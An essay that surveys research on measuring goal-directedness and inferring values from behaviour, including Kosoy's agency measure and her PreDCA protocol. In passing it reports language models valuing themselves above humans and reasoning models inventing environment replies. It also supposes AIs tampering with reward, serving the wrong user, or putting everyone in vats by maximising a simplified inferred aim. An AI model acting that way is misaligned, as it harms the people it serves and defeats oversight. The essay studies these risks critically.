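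Most of these results are sensible. The triangle that reached the blue balloon took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but it still counts as an agent because that balloon is so hard to reach. One might want to say that the wall-follower is trying to avoid walls, but the rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" explains its path without any aim. (The test could not have credited it with that aim anyway, since the only goals on the list were the balloons.)

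The method wrongly classified the triangle that switched goals as a device, by a margin of 40 bits, because an agent with one fixed goal would hardly ever take such a path. Orseau and colleagues then changed the agent hypothesis to allow goal switches, with a probability that shrinks as the path gets longer. This reduced the number of bits needed to describe the path under the agent hypothesis from 133 to 44, and the method then classified the triangle as an agent by a wide margin.

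Neither hypothesis was any use for the random path. With four moves to choose from, recording 100 moves takes 200 bits without a hypothesis, and it took more than that under either hypothesis. The method still gave "device" a probability of 92%, because it had to divide the probability between the two.

Unlike Kosoy's test, this one selects the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour. For the weak chess player, that would be capturing pieces. The test also assumes that the triangle knows the grid, which avoids the problem of separating beliefs from preferences.

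Both approaches have difficulty deciding how to penalise computation. "Work out the quickest way to the red balloon and take the next step" is itself a mechanical rule, so if computation isn't penalised, describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time. But they don't penalise agents for planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They don't derive the size of this penalty, and Kosoy doesn't say how heavily her approach should penalise time and memory.

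### How well a goal predicts a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also score a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, but they allow for every level of competence. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and knows which side the cheese is on. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time. For each possible rate of success, they take the most random policy that succeeds that often, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. They then pick the policy that best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better it does than guessing. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

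MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the agent's policy, and π′ ranges over the most random policies for each level of success under U. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour.

The best prediction for this mouse is that it goes towards the cheese with 80% probability. The average log probability of that prediction is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2, or −0.50, while guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score for wanting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

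A mouse that ran *away* from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19 for wanting cheese. This is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance could fix this. That would mean adopting Kosoy's assumption that agents try to succeed.

To compute MEG, MacDermott and colleagues use a single number to represent how reliably the model agent picks good actions. A program works out the model's policy by reasoning backwards from the last step, then compares its expected utility with the real agent's. It raises the number if the real agent does better and lowers it if the real agent does worse. There is only one maximum, so this procedure always approaches the right value.

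When the agent's utility function is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of functions. In the mouse and cheese example, there are only three to try: more cheese is better, less is better, or it doesn't matter. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the program adjusts the network to search for the highest score. This search may stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

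The contrived utility function would win here too if utility could depend on the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting utility depend only on other things, such as where the agent is. They mention Kosoy's solution, a penalty for complicated functions, as an alternative.

The measure was tested on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the top right corner. The agent gains 10 in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else, and a wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the cliff. In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy for this reward, except that a certain share of its moves were random.

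| Share of random moves | Score for the agent's real reward | Score for the best function the network found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But the gap between the columns is a problem for attributing preferences this way. With 10% random moves, the network found a utility function that scored about ten times as high as the reward the agent was really following, so crediting the agent with its highest-scoring utility function would get its preferences wrong.

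The likely cause is that slips near a cliff greatly reduce the agent's total reward, so MEG compares it with a much more random policy that does equally badly. The same thing would happen to the weak chess player. The most random policy that beats a grandmaster once in 10,000 games plays almost at random, so it would hardly predict the weak player's moves, and he would score close to zero for wanting to win. Kosoy's comparison with other players avoids this problem.

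In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies can do well, which is close to Kosoy's reasoning. The score for the best function the network found stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the real reward did. Kosoy's measure would penalise that function for the extra bits needed to single out those squares, as it did for the robot that reached the door by way of the kitchen.

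MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. They present this as an advantage, because we don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But it is a drawback for attributing preferences. The mother who can help her son only by sending money would score at least as high for wanting the money to arrive as for wanting him to be well, so the score gives us no reason to favour the second attribution.

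They acknowledge several other limits. Computing MEG requires running other policies in the agent's environment, so records of its behaviour aren't enough. The computation may be too slow for large problems. The score depends on which variables one thinks of measuring, so an agent with a goal nobody considered may look aimless. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places.

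### Counting the goals that a policy serves

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe their measure as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's. They point out that hers would require a search through all utility functions and all universal Turing machines. Instead of looking for the one goal that an agent serves best, they ask how often its policy would be the best one for a goal picked at random:

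G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible policies, and one of them comes up 1% of the time when we pick a reward function at random and solve for the best policy. Its score is 0.01 × 1,024, or about 10. An agent with this policy behaves as if it has a goal, but the score doesn't identify the goal. In another version, the random reward functions give reward in only a few places, as a rough substitute for Kosoy's preference for utility functions with short descriptions.

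Working through all the reward functions would take far too long, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to predict which of the two sources a policy came from. If a classifier assigns a 90% probability to a policy having come from a reward function, G is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Xu and Rivera began with 10,000 tiny worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Policies made to earn reward were less likely to stay in the same state for good, which was the most useful clue, and they tended to pass through states with more ways out. But in worlds where each action led to a random mixture of states, the method had almost no information to use. When Xu and Rivera solved such worlds for 10,000 random reward functions, the most common best policy turned up at most three times.

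Xu and Rivera next used a simple computer game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops him off. Their classifiers learned to tell policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on rewards everywhere. But when the researchers changed 70 to 80 of some trained taxis' actions so that the taxis got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings stayed roughly the same. The ratings also didn't change when the researchers swapped the six actions in pairs throughout a policy, which should ruin it. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often the taxi stayed where it was. They call these results inconclusive and add that it is hard to find test cases where everyone agrees how goal-directed a policy is.

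Their last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies on school mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with feedback on a single random token per text. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of feedback from the copies' internal activity, including in copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies with feedback on ten tokens between the two groups. Its accuracy was above 70% for copies with feedback on every token.

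This result is far from a measure of goals. The classifier detects how the model was trained, and training with sparse feedback may not make a language model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier might not work on other models, since they tried only one.

### Asking a language model what it prefers

A more direct method with a language model is to ask it what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between two events at a time, answering only "A" or "B". Because a model's answer can depend on the order of the options, they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

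They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Every event x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. If the utilities differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

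Larger models gave more decisive and more consistent answers. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report values they find shocking, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

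The consistency is evidence against the idea that the answers are just noise, but it doesn't rule out that a model has learned from its training text how a certain sort of person would rank the events. Combining the two orders also makes a model that always answers "A" appear indifferent between the options, when its answers don't depend on them at all.

A good fit of this kind does not imply a high score on Kosoy's measure. Suppose a model's answers fit one strict ranking of the 500 events perfectly. There are 124,750 pairs, so listing the answers one by one takes 124,750 bits, while listing the ranking takes only about 3,770. By Dennett's standard, the ranking is a very impressive pattern. But Kosoy's score would be about zero, because the utility function takes about 3,770 bits to state and a program that always picks the higher event needs little more than the same ranking. If the ranking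 has a shorter description, both lengths shrink together and the score stays near zero.

The answers also don't bring anything about, so a model that picks the parrot doesn't get a parrot. Under MEG, an agent always scores zero for outcomes it can't affect, so these answers alone would give the model a score of zero for all 500 events. Supposing that the model believes its answers come true would add a claim about its beliefs that the answers don't support.

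A fitted utility function might still predict what a model does when its actions have consequences, as people's stated preferences are some guide to what they do, though not always a good one. But to show that a model wants parrots in Kosoy's sense, we would have to see it obtain parrots in circumstances where few equally simple programs could.

### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied what models do with a goal once they have one. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate these, they compare its results with the best it could have done given its abilities:

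GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough that its towers should average 17 cm, but they average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

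Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately, then simulated what the model would achieve if it used those abilities fully. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and a passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model.

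They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even on these modest tasks. The models usually took too few measurements when finding a block's height was one step in a larger task, though they measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close enough to 1 that the shortfall may be due to chance. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about the model.

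Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may make the weaker models look better than they are. They couldn't test reasoning models systematically, because these often invented the environment's replies. The results may therefore not hold for later models, many of which reason at length before they act. If a model doesn't use its full ability on the separate parts either, the test will underestimate that ability, and the model's low effort on the whole task will look like full effort.

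Unlike Kosoy's measure, this one requires a known goal and corrects for ability. The weak chess player could score 1 for wanting to win if he uses everything he knows. A much stronger player who was hardly trying would score far lower, even if she had the same chance of winning. Kosoy's measure would give them the same score if they had the same policy. An engineer could therefore use a test of effort to learn how fully a model uses its abilities, which Kosoy's score leaves out, but not to find a goal that nobody has given the model.

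*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats ability as a confounding factor. It reports tests of a language model agent's basic abilities, followed by tests in altered versions of its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But goal-like cues unrelated to its task affected its behaviour. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour near such a cue might infer the wrong one.

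### The agent that planned a party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs and desires. A language agent combines a language model with files for memories, goals and plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town where each resident is a language agent with a written backstory. The program stores each resident's observations as sentences, picks out the important ones and uses the language model to turn them into a plan for the next day.

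One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She met every other resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions. According to interpretationism, she wanted to hold the party if attributing that desire to her makes the best sense of her behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it does, because nothing else would connect all her conversations. Bennett required this kind of unity, which the thermostat lacked.

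She is also a better candidate than Block's lookup table. Her beliefs are separate sentences in a file, and changing one can change her plans. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires must be distinct states inside the agent could therefore accept that she has them.

Kosoy's test may be harder for her to pass, because a short script that sent every resident the same invitation might also have filled the room. If so, she would score low for wanting a well-attended party, even if it seems natural to say she wanted one. She might score higher for wanting a party that suited everyone's tastes, because that would be harder to arrange with a script.

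Her case also complicates the results about stated preferences. The same language model can run every resident in Smallville, and each resident has different goals because someone wrote a different backstory. The utility function that fits a model's answers without a backstory may be a poor guide to what an agent built on that model will pursue. We would first have to decide whether we are attributing preferences to the model or the agent.

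One reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini is that behaviour isn't enough for belief or desire. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning that it is false. On his view, if language agents aren't conscious, they are at most borderline believers. Some philosophers similarly hold that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when it seems to happen, which implies that an agent without feelings has no desires.

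Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone who acted purely out of duty, and took no pleasure in it, would still have a desire that moved them to act. They add that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. This seems right about how people ordinarily use the words "belief" and "desire". The point matters less for Kosoy's purposes than for theirs, because she wants to know what an agent's behaviour is aimed at, while they want to know whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly.

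The researcher Murray Shanahan has warned that words like "believes" and "intends" mislead us when we apply them to language models. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) respond by giving "intends" a testable meaning. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if it would no longer need that action once some other action was sure to cause the outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

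We could try this on the party planner by telling her that every resident will come whether or not she invites them. If she stops sending invitations but still asks people what they would like to do, she was inviting them so that they would come, and had some other reason for asking. If she carries on as before, perhaps the invitations were just what the language model writes when a story mentions a party.

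Ward and colleagues prove that intentions inferred from behaviour match the agent's own reasons, but only for agents that always adapt in the best way when circumstances change, and change their behaviour only to gain utility. The models that took too few measurements of their blocks don't meet this condition. If the party planner keeps sending unneeded invitations, she may have had no goal, or she may not have noticed that she had already achieved it.

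## Would the method find what humans value?

Researchers could usually check their measures against a goal they had built into the taxi or the triangle. Nobody builds a goal into a person, so we can't check Kosoy's method that way. We can only try it on people whose values seem fairly clear and ask whether we would want an AI to act on the result.

### Skills that people don't value

Nora is a trial lawyer who wins nearly all her cases. She does the job for the money. She cares most about her friends, but she is bad at friendship, and often forgets to ring them or says the wrong thing. Suppose the shortest program that could win as many cases has 5,000 bits, while 300 bits would be enough to be as good a friend as she is. If each aim takes 100 bits to state, winning cases scores 4,900 and friendship scores 200. Kosoy's method would conclude that Nora wants to win cases. (All the figures about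 Nora are invented.)

Nora's case raises this problem because she is best at something she values only for the salary. The weak chess player's case didn't, because he wanted to win and was better at winning than at any of the other aims we considered.

A defender could reply that the score covers Nora's whole policy, so a skill counts only as far as she uses it. This does rule out many skills, such as walking on two legs. Walking takes a long program, and "stay on your feet" is a short aim. But Nora sits at a desk all day and lies down at night, so a much shorter program could match her at that aim by leaning her body against a wall for a few hours. It could match her at "never fall over" by lying still.

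Her policy also includes giving up the law at once if she inherits a fortune. Most of us would take this as strong evidence that she never cared about winning for its own sake. But the method uses expected utility, which weights each possibility by how likely Nora thinks it is. Suppose she wins 90% of her cases and gives herself a one in 1,000 chance of inheriting. Giving up the law in that event lowers her expected result from 0.9 to 0.8991, and a program that wins 89.91% of cases can hardly be much shorter than one that wins 90%. The choices that would reveal most about her values may therefore have almost no effect on her score.

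The objection is weaker when the skill serves the end. Suppose Nora also wants to support her children, and practising law is the only way to earn as much as she does. A program can then match her at supporting them only by winning about as many cases, so her legal skill counts towards the score for this aim too. But if a 400-bit program could earn as much by renting out flats, supporting her children can't score more than 400. The method would then treat winning cases as her end, when it is only a means, because she earns her living in a harder way than necessary.

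A single utility function could also value both winning and friendship. Suppose Nora scores 0.9 for winning 90% of her cases and 0.3 for friendship. If both count equally, her average is 0.6, and a program that scores 0.8 for friendship can match her by winning 40% of its cases. That is probably far easier than winning 90%. So the method will tend to give friendship less weight the worse she is at it.

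Kosoy could answer that people who neglect their friends often care about them less than they claim. This is sometimes true, but a shy man may long for friends and still have none. To distinguish him from someone indifferent, we would need to know what he could have achieved with his abilities, as in Everitt and colleagues' tests of effort. Kosoy's score doesn't take this into account.

### Whether people have a utility function

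The method also assumes that a utility function is the right thing to look for. Kosoy thinks this depends on whether a utility function is a good standard for judging people's decisions. She doesn't claim that people behave as if they were maximising one.

Kosoy points out that when no utility function fits a behaviour, we call it a "cognitive bias", which suggests that we think it has bad results. For example, a shopper might cross town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer. If someone points out the inconsistency, he is more likely to say that one of the choices was silly than to conclude that he doesn't know what he wants. She infers that we can separate behaviour into a rational and an irrational part, and that the rational part reveals the utility function. She allows that people may value some quirks of their minds for their own sake, and so may not want to become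 perfectly rational.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she adds that people who learn about a bias usually change their behaviour, unless the bias is too minor to bother with. She also suspects that many of the findings about irrational behaviour wouldn't replicate. Her method can take that change in behaviour into account, because the shopper's policy includes what he does after hearing the explanation. But the argument applies only to choices that people themselves regard as mistakes, and as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, people disagree about which choices those are.

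Kosoy once argued more generally that behaviour must reveal a person's utility function, because otherwise we would have to believe that values exist somewhere outside the physical universe. This overlooks two possibilities. Someone's values could depend on physical facts about their brain that their behaviour doesn't reveal, or the physical facts might determine only some of their values and leave others open.

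Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are a poor representation of human values in any case. One of their targets is a common model of human error called *Boltzmann rationality*. It says that the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors aren't just random slips. People misjudge small probabilities, for instance, and react differently to the same choice when someone describes it in other words. This doesn't affect Kosoy, because she measures how well people do overall and needs no model of their errors.

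Their second objection, which does affect her, is that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose Tomas can become a village doctor or join an orchestra, and neither life seems better to him. They don't seem exactly equal either, because an extra €100 a month from the orchestra wouldn't settle the matter. No utility function can represent this, because if the two lives had equal utility, any extra money would decide it.

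Kosoy's argument about biases doesn't help here, because Tomas needn't think he is making a mistake. Her method would still return a utility function, which would probably rank one life slightly above the other. An AI that maximised it might push him towards a career for no good reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers, or a range of numbers, for each outcome, so that neither option has to rank above the other. Kosoy could achieve something similar by letting the AI act only where all the high-scoring utility functions agree, as Lewis suggested for people whose best interpretations conflict.

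Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If a friend who has written a bad novel asks a woman what she thinks of it, she may have no preference about what to say until she has considered what honesty and kindness require. A utility function could record her decision but might not contain the considerations behind it, which an AI would need to judge a new case. In Kosoy's defence, the shortest function that covers thousands of such decisions might well refer to something like kindness, though not necessarily her idea of it.

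Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' last objection is that expected utility theory covers how to pursue an aim but not whether the aim is acceptable, so an AI that had correctly inferred a man's desire for revenge would help him take it. They would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on. A good assistant would refuse to help with the revenge, and could leave Tomas to choose his own career.

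Kosoy thinks we can't ask whether an AI is good for us without assuming that we have fairly definite values and choose according to them. She compares this to speaking of the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though there is no exact fact about which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reason to think of people as having values, but those values could take the form of standards and reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Kosoy chooses utility functions in particular because a large body of successful theory uses them. She would reconsider if someone offered a clearly better alternative, or showed that some specific problem couldn't be solved with utility functions.

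### A committee and its compromise

Some people think a person is made up of several agents with different aims. Kosoy replies that these agents might cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent. Paul Christiano had raised a similar case in their forum exchange when he asked what her method would imply about a committee.

He agreed with her that there were utility functions we would be happy for an AI to maximise, and that we would have to observe people to find one. He also thought that working backwards from behaviour to aims might help. But he doubted that we could find the right function by asking what someone is most effective at achieving. For a committee, the right answer seems to be whatever compromise its members would reach by bargaining, and he couldn't see how the method would find it.

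Kosoy first considered a committee that already acts efficiently, meaning no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another. Suppose Dora and Emil have to divide a town's budget between a library and a swimming pool.

| Plan | Value to Dora | Value to Emil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything to the library | 10 | 0 |
| Most to the library | 8.5 | 5 |
| Even split | 7 | 7 |
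| Most to the pool | 5 | 8.5 |
| Everything to the pool | 0 | 10 |

(All figures invented.)

They choose the even split, which is efficient. Kosoy points out that an efficient choice always maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities,

U = c · U(Dora) + (1 − c) · U(Emil).

If the only alternatives were the first and last plans, the even split would be best for any c between 0.3 and 0.7. With all five plans available, it is best only if c is between about 0.43 and 0.57. The utility functions that fit a choice form a *cone*, meaning that the sum of any two of them, or a positive multiple of any one, also fits. Kosoy would pick a function from inside the cone. She expects the cone to narrow as the situation becomes more complex, so the function she picks should be close to the right one. Here, it would give Dora and Emil roughly equal weight.

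An AI could then look for plans that the committee couldn't have carried out. Suppose it finds one worth 30 to Dora and 2 to Emil, and another worth 18 to Dora and 12 to Emil. With equal weights, it would choose the first, because the total is 32 rather than 30. Emil would get 2, down from 7 before the AI helped.

Dora and Emil might well have agreed on the second plan by bargaining. A standard theory of bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash, predicts that people will choose the plan with the largest product of their gains. If both get nothing without a deal, this theory also predicts the even split in the original table, where the product is 49. But it predicts that they would choose the second of the new plans, with a product of 216, over the first, with a product of 60. Kosoy noticed that a bargain over the old options may not carry over to the new ones. She wasn't sure whether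 this was a serious flaw, but it clearly is for Emil.

Christiano's main objection was that she had assumed away the difficulty. Almost no real committee has found an efficient compromise. Suppose Dora and Emil take turns, so the library gets everything one year and the pool gets everything the next. Each of them averages 5 a year, when an even split would give them both 7. Taking turns doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their utilities, so the cone contains no such sum.

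Looking for the aim that the committee serves most intelligently doesn't help. If Dora and Emil count equally, every plan in the table does at least as well as taking turns, so the committee gets no credit for pursuing a fair compromise. "Give each of them a turn" would score much better, because few sequences of plans achieve it. We would conclude that Dora and Emil want to take turns, even if they would happily stop as soon as someone suggested the even split. Their policy includes how they would respond to that suggestion, but their response has little effect on the score if they think the suggestion is unlikely, as with Nora's inheritance.

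### Where long reflection would lead

Kosoy then argued that a good method would recover what the committee would decide after long deliberation. She saw no difference in principle between a committee acting inefficiently and a person acting irrationally. She attributed both to limited computing power and unusual beliefs about things not yet worked out. Dora and Emil, for example, may never have realised that half the budget would pay for a decent library. The method would give more weight to what they choose once they realise this, as it did for the man who took a homeopathic pill only when he was in a hurry.

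This reply assumes that more thought would lead them to the compromise. But they may already know about the even split and reject it because neither trusts the other to stick to it. Long deliberation may also have no single result. They might settle on the even split if they hear from an architect first, and on a bigger library if they hear from an accountant first. The method could then give a definite answer only by assuming that some ways of deliberating are better than others.

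Another participant asked about aliens who think their values depend on philosophical problems they haven't solved. Someone who wants to help them could wait for them to find the answers, learn to do philosophy as they do, or simulate them until they finish. Kosoy said her approach was closest to the simulation. She imagined that the aliens hold red cubes sacred and blue egg-shaped objects abhorrent, and disagree about blue cubes. If they would conclude after enough thought that blue cubes are sacred too, an AI should value blue cubes on their behalf. In her example, it is a logical fact that they would reach this conclusion, but she doesn't show how an AI could learn this fact from the aliens' choices so far without predicting how they would reflect. Christiano had the same doubt about the committee.

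His own proposal at the time was to rely on reflection directly, by defining the AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would write down after thinking for a very long time in a virtual environment. This would not require a theory of what agents are, but it leaves open which environment to use and how long the person should think.

Kosoy objected that no AI could run such a simulation, or easily learn to predict its result. She thought her own method would be easier to learn. Developers could create many artificial agents with known utility functions, train a program to infer those functions from the agents' behaviour, and then apply the program to a human.

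Christiano replied that the artificial agents and their world would have to be about as complex as people in the real world, or the human would be unlike anything in the training data. He expected developers to build powerful AI before they could simulate anything so complex. Kosoy thought the agents would only have to be as complex as the AI's own model of people. But an AI can tell that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't work out how, so Christiano thought the artificial agents would have to solve them too. Kosoy suggested generating each solution before its puzzle and giving the agent the solution. This works for Sudoku, but Christiano pointed out that not every problem can be generated from its solution, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

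### From a person's policy to an AI's goal

Kosoy later built the idea into a protocol for an AI that would find out what its user wants and pursue it. She first called it *PreDCA*, after its three stages of precursor detection, classification and assistance. A later version was called *Physicalist Superimitation*, and its current name is *Computational Superimitation*. "Superimitation" means pursuing someone else's goals much more effectively than they do.

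The protocol relies on Kosoy's theory of an AI that forms hypotheses about the physical world and about what programs output. A program counts as running somewhere if the physical world there would be different had the program's output been different. For example, if a robot turns left when a certain program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, that program is running in the robot. An AI could in principle use this test to find all the programs the universe is running, including those in people's brains, and then use Kosoy's agency measure to decide which are agents.

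The *precursors* are the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. They include the engineer who switched it on, and perhaps her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded the Earth long ago. In the classification stage, the AI has to pick out the engineer. Kosoy suggests starting the AI in a room where the engineer can see all its output and it can watch her through a camera. The two would then affect each other more quickly and directly than either affects anyone else. The AI could also use a rough scientific model of humans to exclude the cat and the aliens.

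It then infers the engineer's utility function. In one published summary of PreDCA, the probability of each candidate U is

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / p(U),

where p(U) is the probability that a random policy does at least as well under U as hers does. This is the counting version of Kosoy's measure in another form, and each extra bit of score doubles a candidate's probability. For the robot that passed ten junctions, the four supposed aims scored 5, 4, 0 and −3. If these were the only candidates, "reach the door" would have a probability of about 65%, and "reach the door by way of the kitchen" about 33%. The aim of making exactly those ten turns would get 2%, and turning left at the first junction 0.3%. An AI that helped the robot might therefore go through the kitchen if this cost almost nothing.

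A reader of the summary noticed that the result depends on how we choose the random policies. Suppose another robot passes 1,000 junctions and turns left and right alternately. If all routes are equally likely, a random policy has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching it. The aim "turn left and right alternately" might take 15 bits to state, so it would score 985, even though it only describes what the robot does. Kosoy avoids this by drawing the policies from random programs. A program for turning left and right alternately also takes about 15 bits, so a random policy has about a 1 in 2¹⁵ chance of matching the robot, and the score falls to about zero.

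The AI uses only the engineer's policy from before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants. It also has no reward signal to tamper with. But it could identify the wrong user. A hypothesis in which another agent is simulating the AI's whole world could be simpler than the true laws of physics, and an AI that believed it might serve whoever that agent wanted it to serve. Kosoy hopes that her theory and careful rules for choosing the user will prevent this.

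She counts the AI as successful if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs, updated on whatever the AI observes. Like the helper who kept the woman's beliefs and utilities together when packing her umbrella, such an AI would repeat some of the user's mistakes.

Kosoy describes the protocol for a single user and leaves others to extend it to groups. They would have to decide how much weight to give each person, which raises the problem of Dora and Emil again.

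### Present values and considered ones

Another reader objected that the protocol would find what people value now, not what they would value if they were wiser. For example, suppose someone wants to make people happy. A simple version of this aim defines happiness as a certain chemical state of the brain, which could be achieved by keeping everyone's brain in a vat and feeding it the right chemicals. After reflection, that person wouldn't count this as happiness.

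People have never had a chance to put everyone in vats, so an ordinary person's behaviour serves both aims about equally well. But the simpler aim has a shorter description. If the difference is 30 bits, the formula makes the simpler aim about a billion times as probable as the other, and an AI that acted on it would put everyone in vats.

The person would presumably refuse if someone offered to build them, and this refusal is part of the person's policy. But the refusal gets little weight if the person thinks the offer is unlikely. Nora's inheritance was a harmless case of this problem, because we only wanted to know why she worked. A powerful AI can create circumstances that its user thought would almost certainly never arise, and those are the circumstances in which the two aims lead to completely different actions.

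Kosoy could reply, as she did to Christiano, that a better formula would give more weight to considered choices. This may work when reflection corrects a factual mistake, but it is less clear what should happen when reflection seems to change what a person wants. Suppose a man enjoys meat but would give it up after visiting a slaughterhouse. Perhaps he already cares about animals and would learn something relevant, or perhaps the visit would give him a new value. An AI that looks only at his policy from before it began to influence him has to decide between these explanations, because if the visit would give him a new value, the AI should keep helping him get meat.

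The same problem arises for whole societies. Many people in past centuries approved of slavery, and an AI that inferred and maximised their values might have preserved it indefinitely. People today may be making moral mistakes that their descendants would recognise. The protocol would allow for this only if the utility functions it inferred left room for people to change their minds. Some people value being open to persuasion, and their behaviour might show it.

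### The state of the work

Kosoy still describes the protocol as informal. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application to hire a researcher, she calls it only "one candidate approach". She ran the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) with one colleague, Alex Appel, and they had spent about $400,000 the previous year. The application raised nothing. She had also planned a programme to train people in her research agenda but cancelled it that year for lack of funding, according to a note in *gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*.

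The application lists three main areas of research: how learning algorithms can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, how agents can reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about one another. None of these is inferring what someone values. Recent papers connected with the agenda also deal with these foundations. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), by Kosoy, contributes to learning theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies her theory of uncertainty to artificial learners, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites her agenda in a study of a simpler learning problem.

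This order of work makes sense if she is right that a realistic version of the measure needs a better prior and a way to penalise computation. But it means nobody has tried the full method on a person, or even on a simple artificial agent with a known goal.

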